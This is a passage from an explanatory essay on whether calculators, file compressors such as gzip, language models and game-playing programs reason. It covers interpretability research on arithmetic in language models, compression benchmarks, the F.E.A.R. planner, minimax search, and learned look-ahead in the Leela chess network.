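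Those 28 neurons also do the addition in questions about months, weekdays and hours. Feucht and colleagues asked the model which month comes six months after August. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 into February, rather than stepping round the circle in which it represents the months. When they copied the relevant part of its internal state from such a question into an ordinary addition problem, the model gave the expected number in over 60% of cases (sometimes with 100 added, so 114 instead of 14) and never a month. Even for questions that the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the copied state produced the correct sum, 30, in 63% of trials, so the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into the right month.

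In the terms of the previous section, this looks more like a general rule than a set of learned associations, since one procedure works on several subjects. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) extends this to different ways of posing a problem. In three Llama models, a shared core of neurons handles a sum whether it appears as an equation, a word problem or Python code. When a model got a sum right in one format and wrong in another, copying those neurons' activity from the successful run corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. This shows that the formats share a code, because activity copied from Python would otherwise be useless in a word problem. It does not explain why the failed runs failed, since the copied activity may have carried the answer with it.

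*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) found a clear division of work in models that are good at arithmetic, where attention moves information between tokens and the feed-forward layers combine it. It found no such division in models that do arithmetic poorly.

### Where the sums go wrong

A calculator works from right to left, so each carry is ready when the next column needs it. A language model writes the leftmost digit first and has to anticipate carries from columns it has not yet written. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied how Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, copes with this when it adds three ten-digit numbers. Take a shorter sum, 123 + 392 + 136. The tens column adds up to 14 and the units to 11. Seen from the hundreds column, what is coming from the right is

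14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51

and the true carry is the whole-number part, 1. The hundreds digit is therefore 5 + 1, or 6, and the full answer is 651. Wen and colleagues found that the model's internal states vary smoothly with the 1.51 and do not simply record a clean 1. They propose that the model estimates this quantity with some noise and then rounds it down. A true value of 1.51 is safe, but 1.98 can come out as 2.01, and then the digit is one too high. This predicts errors of exactly one, concentrated where the quantity is close to a whole number, and that is the pattern they observed. The correct digit is often still recoverable from the internal state when the model writes the wrong one.

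The calculator's circuits also run on voltages that vary continuously and carry noise. But each gate pushes its output towards one of two levels, so a small disturbance dies out before it reaches the next column. This design makes the calculator exact, and a network could in principle be exact too. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes a small transformer that learned to add whole numbers of a given length. The researchers verified its method in full. When they inserted it into a larger network and trained that network to subtract as well, the larger network reused much of the addition circuitry. Approximate arithmetic is therefore what general language models happened to learn from text, not a limit on transformers.

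In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply Kripke's puzzle to language models. A model's training examples, like a person's past sums, are finite, so success on sums like those cannot show that it has learned addition. Barman and colleagues gave models an explicit rule for adding column by column and asked them to write out every step. As the numbers grew from 5 to 35 digits, the accuracy of Qwen3-32B fell from 90% to 39%, and that of Llama 3.1 70B fell from 82% to zero.

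Careless people also do worse on longer sums, so a decline alone proves little. If the models made slips at a constant rate per column, Qwen's 90% at five digits would fall to about 48% at thirty-five, and Llama's 82% to about 25%. Qwen comes fairly close to this, while Llama does much worse, as one would expect if its method stopped working beyond a certain length. But only 24 of Qwen's 90 correct five-digit sums came with correctly written steps. In the other 66, it reached the right answer without carrying out the rule as given. Stronger models will fail at other lengths or not at all, so the percentages matter less than how often a right answer came without the right procedure.

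### What the sum is for

For addition alone, the calculator is better by any standard of rule-following. It meets Lawrence and Maasch's requirement of exact rule application, while these language models often do not when judged by the rule of column addition. If reasoning is only exact rule application, then the calculator reasons, and a model that adds without writing out the steps reasons badly, if at all.

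In one of the word problems Barman and colleagues used, Janet's farm produces 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest at $2 each, and the task is to find how much she earns. A calculator will return 18 once somebody types in (16 − 3 − 4) × 2. That person first has to see that the eggs she eats and the eggs she bakes with both reduce what she can sell, and that the price applies only to what is left. Most of us would call that the reasoning in the problem, and the calculator does none of it.

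Barman and colleagues tested the two jobs separately by asking models to write a formula for a problem like Janet's, and then to apply it to a matching problem about, say, a laboratory selling ceramic parts. Qwen3-32B wrote the correct formula for 191 of 214 problems. With ordinary numbers, it then got 181 of those 191 right. With much larger or more awkward numbers, it got only 90 right, although its formulas were as good as before. It failed at the calculation, which a two-dollar calculator does perfectly. The researchers made writing the formula easier by telling the models which quantities to use as variables, and some of the original problems may have been in the training data.

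Rapaport listed interpreting its own output among the abilities Cal lacks. A language model can write that 18 is Janet's daily income in dollars, then use that in the next line to work out her income for a week. Whether it does so because it takes the first result to support the second is harder to establish, since a model's explanation can differ from how it got its answer. In the exchange about 36 + 59, the model explained 95 by adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, which is a good justification but not how it had arrived at 95. By the standard of Boghossian's taking condition, the model had a reason to offer but had not drawn its conclusion because of it. Similarly, a person who remembers that 6 and 9 make 15 can prove it by counting if asked, but didn't get the answer that way.

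## File compressors and language models as compressors

A file compressor such as gzip makes a file smaller and can later restore it exactly. Hardly anyone thinks gzip reasons, so it often comes up in arguments about language models. The comparison has a sound mathematical basis, because a program that predicts text well can also compress it well, and vice versa. Some people conclude that language models are only compressors and therefore reason no more than gzip does. Others conclude that compression is a form of intelligence, in which case gzip has a little of it.

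### How gzip works

gzip writes its files in a format called DEFLATE, which Deutsch (1996), in *DEFLATE Compressed Data Format Specification version 1.3*, describes in full. The compressor first looks for text that has occurred before and replaces it with a reference to the earlier copy. In "abracadabra abracadabra", the second word starts 12 characters after the first and has 11 letters, so it becomes "go back 12, copy 11". The "abra" at the end of the first word is also a repeat, and becomes "go back 7, copy 4". The whole text is now

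a, b, r, a, c, a, d, (back 7, copy 4), space, (back 12, copy 11)

or eight characters and two references instead of 23 characters. To restore the text, the decompressor writes out the characters and follows each instruction as it comes to it.

To find repeats, the compressor keeps an index of where each three-character sequence has occurred in the last 32,768 bytes. (A byte is eight bits, or one character of ordinary English text.) At the start of the second "abracadabra", the index lists two earlier places where "abr" occurred. The compressor could copy four letters from the nearer place or eleven from the other, so it chooses the longer match. After finding a match, it can also check whether a longer one begins at the next character. If so, it writes the current character as it is and uses the longer match.

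The compressor then gives common symbols shorter codes, a method called Huffman coding. If a file contained only the letters A to D, and B was the most common, the codes might be 0 for B, 10 for A, 110 for C and 111 for D. No code is the beginning of another, so the decompressor can always detect where one ends. With the format's ready-made codes, the abracadabra example takes 102 bits, or 13 bytes, down from 23 bytes. A real gzip file also has a header and a checksum, which take up more space than compression saves on so short a text. Deutsch says that English text usually shrinks by a factor of 2.5 to 3. No lossless method can shrink every file, because there are fewer short files than long ones and two different files cannot share one compressed version.

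Gzip reasons by Lawrence and Maasch's definition, as does every fixed algorithm. It has a stronger claim to making choices than a calculator does, because it compares possible matches against a goal, a smaller file, before selecting one. Its rule is also general, since it treats novels and spreadsheets alike. But its internal states represent only strings of bytes and where they occurred, not anything the text is about. It is also hard to say what conclusion gzip reaches, since its output is the same text in another form.

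### Why prediction and compression are equivalent

Giving a common symbol a short code amounts to betting that the symbol will come up often. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked out in 1948 how short the codes can be. The ideal cost of a symbol that has probability P is

−log₂ P bits

A symbol with a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit to encode, and one with a probability of 1/1024 takes 10. A good predictor gives a high probability to the symbol that comes next, so the whole text takes few bits.

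Huffman codes cannot quite reach this ideal because they use a whole number of bits for each symbol. A symbol that is 99% certain should need only about 0.014 bits, but its code takes up at least one. Arithmetic coding avoids this by encoding the entire message as a single number between 0 and 1. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the method with the message "AIXI", using an alphabet of only A, I and X. The predictor gives A a probability of 0.45 as the first letter, so the coder keeps the interval from 0 to 0.45. After an A, the predictor gives A a probability of 0.2, I 0.6 and X 0.2. The coder divides the interval in those proportions and keeps I's share, from 0.09 to 0.36. The last two letters narrow the interval to between 0.322 and 0.341. Seven binary digits, 0101010, are enough to specify a number in that interval, whereas the four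 letters take 32 bits as ordinary text.

The final stretch is 0.019 wide, the product of the four probabilities, and −log₂ 0.019 is about 5.7 bits. The coder therefore used little more than one bit beyond that, and the excess stays about that small however long the message is. The decoder runs the same predictor, finds the letter whose stretch contains the number, and repeats this for the next letter.

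Any system that supplies probabilities, including a language model, can serve as the predictor. A language model's training loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, which is also the space the token takes up in the compressed file. As Delétang and colleagues point out, developers who train a model to predict text are therefore also training it to compress text.

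A compressor can also serve as a predictor. One adds each possible next character b to a text, compresses the result, and sees how much longer the file has become. If L is the compressed length in bits, then

P(b | text) ∝ 2^(L(text) − L(text + b))

so the characters that add least to the file get the highest probabilities. Choosing characters in this way, over and over, makes gzip generate text. Delétang and colleagues gave it part of an encyclopedia article about the House of Lords that broke off after the words "he or". One of gzip's continuations began "(0k5Ezatme,isbebmvcsouL". Chinchilla 70B, a language model from Google DeepMind, continued with "she may choose which title to use".

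Delétang and colleagues note that the procedure puts gzip at a disadvantage. gzip saves space by copying whole strings, and trying one character at a time mostly misses those savings. Looking several characters ahead would probably produce better text, though much of it would be copied from earlier in the article.

### How well language models compress

Delétang and colleagues tested Chinchilla 70B on a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches and recorded speech, cut into pieces of 2,048 bytes. According to their abstract, the model compressed the images to 43.4% of their original size and the speech to 16.4%. PNG, an image format, compressed the images to 58.5%, and FLAC, an audio format, compressed the speech to 30.3%. The paper's results table gives 48.0% and 21.0% for the model, which are still better than PNG and FLAC. Chinchilla was trained on text, so they conclude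 that it adapted to the images and sounds from the earlier bytes in each piece.

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports the opposite result for images and sound, where every open model tested made the files larger. Llama 2 7B expanded images to 182% of their original size, although Delétang and colleagues had shrunk theirs to 53% with the same model. The difference may come from how each group entered the data. Delétang's group converted the bytes into ordinary text characters, while Li's group used special tokens reserved for raw bytes, which probably appeared rarely in the training data. Language models therefore seem able to compress images, but not reliably.

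These percentages leave out the model, which anyone restoring the file also needs. Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, take up about 140 gigabytes. If the model counts as part of the compressed file, the gigabyte of Wikipedia grows to 14,008% of its original size. gzip takes up only a few kilobytes, so its figure stays at 32.3%.

Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark*, a long-running public competition, avoids this problem by counting the decompressor. It ranks programs by how far they shrink the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of English Wikipedia. In the March 2026 ranking, nncp came first with 106.6 million bytes, or 0.85 bits per byte of text, plus a decompressor of 0.6 million bytes. gzip needed 322.6 million bytes, or 2.58 bits per byte. nncp uses a transformer but does not have to store a trained one, because its network starts with random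 weights and learns from the text while compressing it. The decompressor repeats the same learning to restore the file. Compression and decompression each take nearly three days, while gzip compresses the file in under two minutes and restores it in 17 seconds.

Large pretrained models compress text even better if their own size isn't counted. Badger and Neligeorge (2025), in *Know Your Limits*, cite 0.54 bits per byte for Llama 3.1 405B and 0.55 for DeepSeek V3, on a more varied collection of text. Tsai (2026) counts the model's size and reports compressing the Wikipedia file to about 18% of its original size without further training, which beats gzip but not nncp. Speed is still an obstacle to everyday use, and Kipf, Schmidt and colleagues complain that recent papers on compression with language models omit it.

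### Are language models only compressors?

Every language model can be used as a compressor, and the better it predicts a file's contents, the shorter it can make the file. This relationship holds however the model arrives at its predictions, so it doesn't support the sceptics' conclusion that language models reason no more than gzip does.

People can be used as compressors too. In 1951 Shannon estimated how predictable English is by asking a person to guess an unfamiliar text letter by letter. Given probabilities for those guesses, arithmetic coding could compress the text as it does with a language model's predictions. If being usable as a compressor ruled out reasoning, people could not reason either. The argument that compressors cannot reason resembles the redescription fallacy from the first section, because it relies on treating one correct description of a system as complete.

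In Mahoney's ranking, programs that use quite different methods compress the file to nearly the same size, so the size alone doesn't show which method a program used. The second-place program, cmix, reduces the file to 108.0 million bytes, about 1% more than first-place nncp. nncp gets its predictions from a transformer, whereas cmix blends the predictions of many separate models.

gzip's compression ratio also doesn't reveal the rules that structure the data, although it does reflect how complicated a language is overall. In *gzip Predicts Data-dependent Scaling Laws*, Pandey (2024) generated artificial languages from random grammars and compressed samples of them with gzip. One grammar had 10 grammatical categories and 500 words, and another had 30 categories, 200 words and much longer rules. Their samples shrank to 32% and 40% of their original size, respectively, which Pandey treats as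 roughly the same. Samples from a third grammar, with only 3 categories and 20 words, shrank to 11%.

A good compression ratio on one kind of data is also little evidence of generality. Delétang and colleagues trained a small transformer, with 3.2 million parameters, on a tenth of the Wikipedia file. It compressed the whole file to 17.7% of its original size, counting the model's own size, which is much better than gzip. But it more than doubled the size of images and speech, which gzip shrinks.

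Li and colleagues used text from different years to test whether language models compress text well because they have stored it. LLaMA 65B, an early model from Meta, was trained mostly on data from 2017 to 2020. It reduced BBC news articles from 2017 to 2022 to an average of 7.2% of their size, and articles from 2023 to 8.0%. The newer articles were slightly harder to compress anyway, since gzip's figure also rose, from 36.5% to 37.3%. The model could not have stored the 2023 articles, because they were written after its training ended. It lost some of its advantage over gzip on them, but its compressed files were still less than a quarter the size of gzip's.

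Memory seems to matter more on Wikipedia, where the model's figure rose from 3.6% to 4.7%. It rose even though the researchers followed the same 500 articles throughout, and later versions presumably kept much of the old wording. The figure for scientific papers stayed almost the same. The model had clearly learned something that carries over to new text, so it does more than recall stored passages. But grammar, style and stock phrases could account for a large part of what it learned, so these results do not show that it reasons.

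### Is compression a form of intelligence?

The opposite argument has a long history. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that takes into account every possible computer program for predicting a sequence. A program q that is ℓ(q) bits long has a weight of 2^−ℓ(q), so a 10-bit program counts for 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. The ideal predictor gives a sequence x the probability

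S(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(q) q(x)

where q(x) is the probability that program q gives it and the sum runs over all the programs. It follows that

−log₂ S(x) ≤ −log₂ q(x) + ℓ(q)

If a 200-bit program predicts the sequence very well, the ideal predictor needs at most 200 bits more than that program to encode the sequence, even if the sequence is a billion symbols long. No real computer can run the ideal predictor, because there is no general way to find out what every program will do.

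The mathematician Gregory Chaitin applied a similar idea to science. He regards a theory as a program that computes the observations, and thinks it explains them only if the program is shorter than the observations. In his view, to understand something is to compress it. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter largely shares this view, and in 2006 he started a prize for compressing Wikipedia. That same year, Mahoney argued in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* that ideal text compression would amount to passing the Turing test. To predict text as well as people do, a program would have to rate "recognize speech" as far more likely than the similar-sounding "reckon eyes peach".

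The writer Ted Chiang gave an example of how understanding helps compression. Suppose a file contains a million sums, such as 27 + 58 = 85. gzip can save space on the repeated digits and signs, but it has to store the answers in some form. A program that can add could leave out the answers and recalculate them when restoring the file. Some text, like this file, compresses best when the program can work out part of the content.

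Even so, a program can compress a great deal without working anything out, as gzip does by finding repeated strings and common letters. But gzip misses other kinds of patterns. A short program can print the first million digits of pi, yet gzip shrinks a file of those digits only to a little under half its size. Most of that saving comes from there being only ten different digits, so each can be stored in far fewer than eight bits. Even if compressing all human writing perfectly required intelligence, some smaller savings might require none.

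Another difficulty is deciding whether to count the program as part of the compressed file. If it counts, gzip beats Chinchilla 70B by a factor of more than 400 on a single gigabyte of Wikipedia, yet hardly anyone would conclude that gzip is more intelligent. Defenders of the view can fairly answer that Chinchilla's size would hardly matter if it had to compress an enormous amount of text. But that means a program's performance on one file is a poor guide to its intelligence.

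Language models that compress text better also tend to be more capable. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared 31 models' scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, programming and mathematics with the number of bits per character each model needed to compress recent web pages, code and mathematical papers. The correlation between average score and bits per character was −0.93, where −1 would mean that scores fell in an exact straight line as bits rose. Within each subject, it was about −0.95. The correlation was clearly weaker when the text did not match the subject of the test, such as when the researchers used web pages to predict mathematics scores.

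Huang and colleagues overstate this correlation when they call it a universal principle. They compared only neural networks trained to predict text, and only well-trained ones that had not yet been further trained as chatbots. In such a group, more data and larger networks could easily improve both compression and test scores. The correlation is useful for comparing similar models, but it doesn't extend to gzip, which works very differently.

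### Using compression to classify texts and solve puzzles

People can use compressors for tasks that seem to require understanding. Two texts that share many phrases compress better together than apart, so the space saved measures how similar they are. To classify a news story, a program can find the labelled stories that save the most space when compressed with it, and copy their label. In 2023 Zhiying Jiang and colleagues reported that this method, using gzip, did better than BERT, a widely used neural network, on several datasets.

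The result attracted a lot of attention until Ken Schutte, a programmer, found a scoring error in the published code. The method classified each text using the labels of the two most similar texts, and when those labels differed, the code counted the answer as correct if either was right. Correct scoring lowered the accuracy and made the method compare less favorably with BERT. Juri Opitz then showed that counting shared words worked as well or better. gzip can sort texts by topic, apparently because texts about the same topic use the same words.

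In 2025 Isaac Liao and Albert Gu published CompressARC, a system that tries to solve puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus by compressing them. In each puzzle, a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a rule, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. CompressARC started each puzzle with an untrained network of about 76,000 parameters and adjusted it to describe that puzzle's grids in as few bits as possible, filling in the missing grid along the way. It solved about 20% of the puzzles in the public evaluation set.

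This is better evidence than the text classifier that compression can lead to a rule, because the missing grid was not available to copy. Much of the success depended on the network's design, though. Liao and Gu built in the assumption that a puzzle normally works the same way when its grids are rotated or its colours swapped. Finding a rule can shorten a description, but whether a system finds one depends on what kinds of rule it can express, and gzip can express hardly any.

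### The blurry JPEG and the limits of memory

Chiang's example of the file of sums comes from a 2023 essay in *The New Yorker*, which compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web. JPEG is a lossy image format, which discards detail and fills the gaps with an approximation. Chiang begins with a photocopier in Germany that altered a floor plan. The plan showed three rooms with areas of 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the copy gave all three as 14.13. To save memory, the machine had stored one image for labels that looked alike. The copy was sharp, so the mistake was hard to notice. Chiang suggests that a chatbot's false statements are errors of the same kind, and that it seems to understand the material because it rephrases it.

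This use of a language model differs from the lossless compression described above. With arithmetic coding, the compressed file contains whatever the model needs to recover the exact text. A chatbot has only its weights, which cannot hold everything it was trained on. In *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (2025), John Morris and colleagues measured the limit by training models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn, so a model can only memorise them. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. When the researchers trained models on real text and increased the amount beyond that capacity, the models memorised less of each passage and got better at predicting new ones.

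Morris and colleagues worked with fairly small models, but their figure of 3.6 bits per parameter gives a rough idea of what larger ones can store. At that rate, DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters, could store about 300 gigabytes. Its 15 trillion training tokens, at roughly four bytes each, come to about 60 terabytes, 200 times as much. Such a model can still reproduce passages that occurred many times in its training data, but it must have lost the exact wording of most of the rest, so Chiang was right that the copy is lossy.

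The comparison is less helpful for understanding what replaces the lost detail. A JPEG decoder always fills gaps in the same simple way, by blending smooth patterns of light and dark. A language model might fill a gap with a phrase that often occurs in similar passages, or it might calculate what belongs there. Chiang thought the language models of the time had not worked out the principles of arithmetic, because they got sums with large numbers wrong. But Llama 3.1 8B has neurons that it uses for both plain sums and questions about months. These neurons carry out a procedure, though imperfectly, which a blurred copy of old sums would not contain.

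## Game bots: scripts, search and learned look-ahead

A bot is a program that controls a character or an opponent in a game. Players describe bots as hunting them, setting traps or changing their minds. The accuracy of these descriptions depends largely on whether the bot compares possible actions before it chooses one. Calculators and simple scripted bots don't, and gzip does so only when it picks among repeated strings. Planners and chess engines do, because programmers wrote the comparison into them, and a few neural networks appear to have learned something similar in training.

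### Scripted opponents

Many games control their characters with a finite state machine, a list of states and rules for switching between them. A guard might have three states: patrol, attack and flee. The program switches the guard from patrol to attack when the player comes within ten metres, and from attack to flee when the guard's health drops below 20%. In each state it runs a fixed routine. The program doesn't work out where an attack would lead or whether fleeing would be better, because the programmer thought about that when writing the rules.

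Such a guard looks clever only in situations the programmer foresaw. If no rule covers bulletproof glass, the guard will keep shooting at a player who stands behind it, much as Kornblith's frog keeps swallowing birdshot. The guard reacts to events but never reaches a conclusion that new information could overturn.

### The planner in F.E.A.R.

F.E.A.R., a shooting game that Monolith Productions released in 2005, became known for its enemy soldiers. *Three States and a Plan* (Orkin, 2006) explains that each soldier has a state machine with only three states, two of them nearly the same, so a soldier only moves somewhere or plays an animation. A separate program, the planner, decides where the soldier goes and which animation it plays.

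The planner is based on STRIPS, a problem solver that researchers at Stanford developed around 1970. The planner describes the world with a few variables, such as whether the target is dead and whether the weapon is loaded. Every action has preconditions, which must hold before the soldier can carry it out, and effects, which hold afterwards. Suppose a soldier with an empty gun has the goal of killing an enemy. The attack action has the effect "target dead" and the precondition "weapon loaded", which is the effect of the reload action. The planner can therefore chain the two actions, so that the soldier reloads and then attacks.

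There may be several plans that reach the goal. The soldier could also run up to the enemy and hit him. Each action has a cost, and the planner looks for the cheapest sequence with A*, a search method that games also use to find routes across a map. A* keeps a list of unfinished plans and always extends the one with the lowest value of

f = g + h

where g is the cost of the actions so far and h is an estimate of the cost still to come. If reloading cost 1, shooting 2, running 4 and hitting 1, the first plan would cost 3 and the second 5, so the soldier would reload and shoot.

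The planner can also make a new plan when an action fails. In Orkin's example, a soldier tries to come through a door while the player holds it shut. The soldier's program records that the door is blocked and plans again, this time to kick the door. When that fails too, it makes a third plan, and the soldier dives through the window. This is revision of the kind the plover showed, because new information made the program abandon its choice of the door.

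The planner is flexible largely because nobody writes out the order of the actions. Late in the development of an earlier Monolith game, the designers wanted characters to switch on the light when they entered a dark room, and the programmers had to revise the state machine inside every goal. With a planner, Orkin writes, they could have added one action, "turn on lights", and made light a precondition of walking. Characters with the same goals can also behave differently if they have different actions. Given the goals of patrolling and killing the enemy, a soldier shoots, an assassin jumps down from a wall and punches, and a rat only patrols, because it has no action that kills anyone.

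However, the planner can use only the actions and variables that programmers gave it. A soldier could not work out that a heavy table would block a door unless someone had written an action for it. The planner's description of the world has room for only one weapon and one target, which saves time but means that a separate routine has to select them before planning starts.

Orkin concludes that planning in real time gives characters the ability to reason, and for a single soldier this is a reasonable description. Orkin also acknowledges that players read more into the soldiers' teamwork than was programmed. Players saw them flank, but the program contains no flanking manoeuvre. A soldier who needs new cover may take a back route to the only free spot and come out at the player's side. The last survivor of a squad calls for reinforcements, although the program cannot send any. The player meets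 more soldiers later in the level anyway and assumes that they came in response.

In F.E.A.R., the program decides what the squad will do and then selects dialogue to match, so the dialogue plays no part in the planning. One player was impressed that the soldiers understood each other's orders, but they didn't need to understand them to act together. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59 was also produced separately from the addition itself.

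### Minimax

A soldier in F.E.A.R. plans as if the player will stay put, and plans again if the player moves. A chess program needs to allow for the opponent's replies from the start. The standard method, minimax, assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program.

Suppose the program can play move A or move B, and the opponent has two replies to each. Higher numbers are better for the program.

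| Program's move | Opponent's first reply | Opponent's second reply | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | min(3, 5) = 3 |
| B | 2 | 9 | min(2, 9) = 2 |

The program plays A, because max(3, 2) = 3. Move B could lead to 9, the best result, but only if the opponent made a mistake.

The program can reach this decision without looking at the 9. Examining A shows that it can get at least 3. If one reply to B leads to 2, B is worth at most 2, whatever the other reply leads to, so the program can drop B as soon as it finds that reply. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, never changes the choice of move, but how much work it saves depends on luck or good guesses about the order in which to examine moves and replies. If the program had looked at the 9 first, it would have needed to look at the 2 as well.

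If every position has b legal moves and the program looks d moves ahead, there are bᵈ final positions. With the best possible ordering and an even d, alpha-beta has to examine only

2b^(d/2) − 1

of them. In the example, b and d are both 2, so it examines three positions out of four. Chess positions have about 35 legal moves on average. Six moves ahead, counting both sides' moves, there are about 1.8 billion final positions, of which a perfectly ordered search would need about 86,000.

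Few searches reach the end of the game, so the program needs an evaluation function, a formula that estimates how good a position is. A simple one counts a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, and subtracts the opponent's total from the program's own.

Minimax does well on several of the six questions. It calculates the value of each move from the values of the possible replies, so later steps use earlier results. The same procedure works for draughts or noughts and crosses if someone supplies the rules and an evaluation function. It works entirely by comparing options against a goal. The step that eliminates B even resembles a short argument: the opponent can limit B to 2, A guarantees 3, so B is not worth playing.

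### Deep Blue and Stockfish

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu built it with 480 specialized chess chips, which together examined between 100 and 200 million positions a second. It used alpha-beta search and followed forcing lines, such as a series of checks, much further than quiet ones. Its evaluation function had about 8,000 terms, covering features such as pawn structure and king safety. The team set many of the weights by hand, with advice from grandmasters, and Deep Blue contained no neural network. Its builders supplied almost all of its chess knowledge, but they could not have said what it should play in most of the positions it reached, and it often found moves they had not expected.

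Stockfish, a free program developed by volunteers, is far stronger than Deep Blue and runs on an ordinary laptop. It still uses alpha-beta, but it is much more selective, searching promising moves deeply and unpromising ones only briefly. It stores the results for positions it has examined, so it doesn't repeat the work when a different order of moves leads to the same position. In 2020 its developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions, and by 2024 they had removed the hand-written formula. Since a move changes only a few of the network's inputs, the program can reuse most of the previous calculation, which makes the network fast enough to evaluate millions of positions.

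Stockfish therefore combines a learned evaluation of single positions with a hand-written search. The network's estimate for one position is closer to a learned association, although nobody has shown that it is only that. The search uses many such estimates to choose a move. Under the European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act, a minimax program with a hand-written evaluation function is not an AI system, so the legal boundary falls between that program and Stockfish, although both choose moves in much the same way.

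### Does a chess program have reasons?

Chess commentators say that an engine gave up a pawn because it wanted to open a line against the king. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) defends this way of talking and uses the chess computer to illustrate three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of nature to its parts, which is hopeless in practice for a computer but is the only way to predict a breakdown. From the design stance, we use our knowledge of the program and assume that it works as intended. From the intentional stance, we assume that the computer wants to win and knows the rules and the position, and we predict that it will do what is sensible given that goal and knowledge.

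The only practical way to predict a strong chess program's moves is to take the intentional stance, which means treating the program as though it had beliefs and purposes. Nobody can follow 100 million positions a second, but anyone who knows chess can predict that the program will take a queen left undefended. Lancaster University's *The Intentional Stance*, a page of course notes, explains Dennett's view that a computer is an intentional system if this stance predicts what it will do, whether or not it "really" has beliefs and purposes.

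Dennett's best-known example comes from a 1977 review of a book by Jerry Fodor, who held that thoughts are sentences in an inner language. A programmer had complained that a rival's chess program thought it should get its queen out early. This was useful to know, because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board. But nothing in the program represented the idea that the queen should come out early, and the habit arose from many other features acting together.

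Critics reply that this only predicts behaviour. Saying that water wants to reach the sea also predicts where it will go. A more serious difficulty is that the stance works equally well for programs that use entirely different methods. Chess has a real counterpart to Block's conversation machine, the endgame tablebase, which stores the outcome of every position with seven or fewer pieces. A program that uses one plays such endings perfectly, and the best way to predict it is to assume that it wants to win and overlooks nothing. But during the game it looks up the stored outcomes instead of working out where moves lead. A computer calculated those outcomes years earlier by working backwards from every possible checkmate.

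In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett argued that beliefs of this kind are more than a convenient fiction, because a pattern is real if recognising it gives a shorter description than listing every detail. By that standard, the program's tendency to move its queen early is as real as the repeated strings that gzip finds. This is a persuasive defence of the pattern, but it leaves open how the program produces the pattern, which is what most accounts of reasoning are about.

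Some of the reasons people give for a chess program's moves match what happens inside it better than others. If a commentator says that Deep Blue rejected a move because it would lose a rook, the search may well have found a line that lost the rook and passed a low value back to the move, which led the program to reject it. Nothing similar inside a program corresponds to "it thinks it should get its queen out early". Researchers can tell these cases apart by reading the code of a hand-written program, but with a neural network they have to run experiments.

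### Leela with its search switched off

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source chess engine modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero. Normally, a neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search program uses those suggestions to explore lines of play, focusing on the moves that look best. The network also plays well without search. It produces a probability for every legal move in a single forward pass, and a bot that plays its suggestions reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

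One explanation is that the network has learned a huge number of rules of thumb, such as "attack two pieces at once with a knight", and never computes what will happen next. Another is that it has learned to look ahead inside its layers. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested the second explanation in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It processes each of the 64 squares as a language model processes a token, so researchers can examine what it computes for a particular square at a particular layer.

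The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles that have only one winning move. They removed the puzzles that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve, since rules of thumb might be enough for those. They also removed the ones Leela itself got wrong, which left about 22,500. In one of these, White's knight move to g6 makes sense only because of the rook move that follows. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4.

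For each puzzle, the researchers altered the board slightly, for instance by adding or removing a piece, so that Leela no longer favoured the winning move. They chose alterations that hardly affected the weaker network. Then they ran Leela on the original board but replaced its internal state for one square, in one layer, with the corresponding state from the altered board. If Leela's choice changed, the network must have been using information stored there.

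They measured the effect in log odds. If p is the probability that the network gives the winning move, the log odds are

ln(p / (1 − p))

In the tenth layer, disturbing the square where the player's next piece would land (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Apart from that square, the square of the immediate move and the altered square, the most influential square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to take 50% down to about 37%. Information about a square that matters two turns later was therefore unusually important to Leela's immediate move.

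The researchers also found a path the information takes. In the twelfth layer, one attention head (one of the parallel units that carry information between squares) often links the landing square of the later move to that of the immediate move. Setting that single link to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Other heads link squares according to how a particular piece moves. When the later move was a rook move, cutting the links from its landing square in the "rook heads" stopped the network from using what the rook would do there. Cutting links in the heads that matched the moving piece lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the longer puzzles.

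Finally, they trained a probe, a small program that predicts a fact from a network's internal state. It identified where the player's piece would land two turns ahead with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights. Together with the interventions, this is good evidence that Leela represents a future move and uses it to choose the current one.

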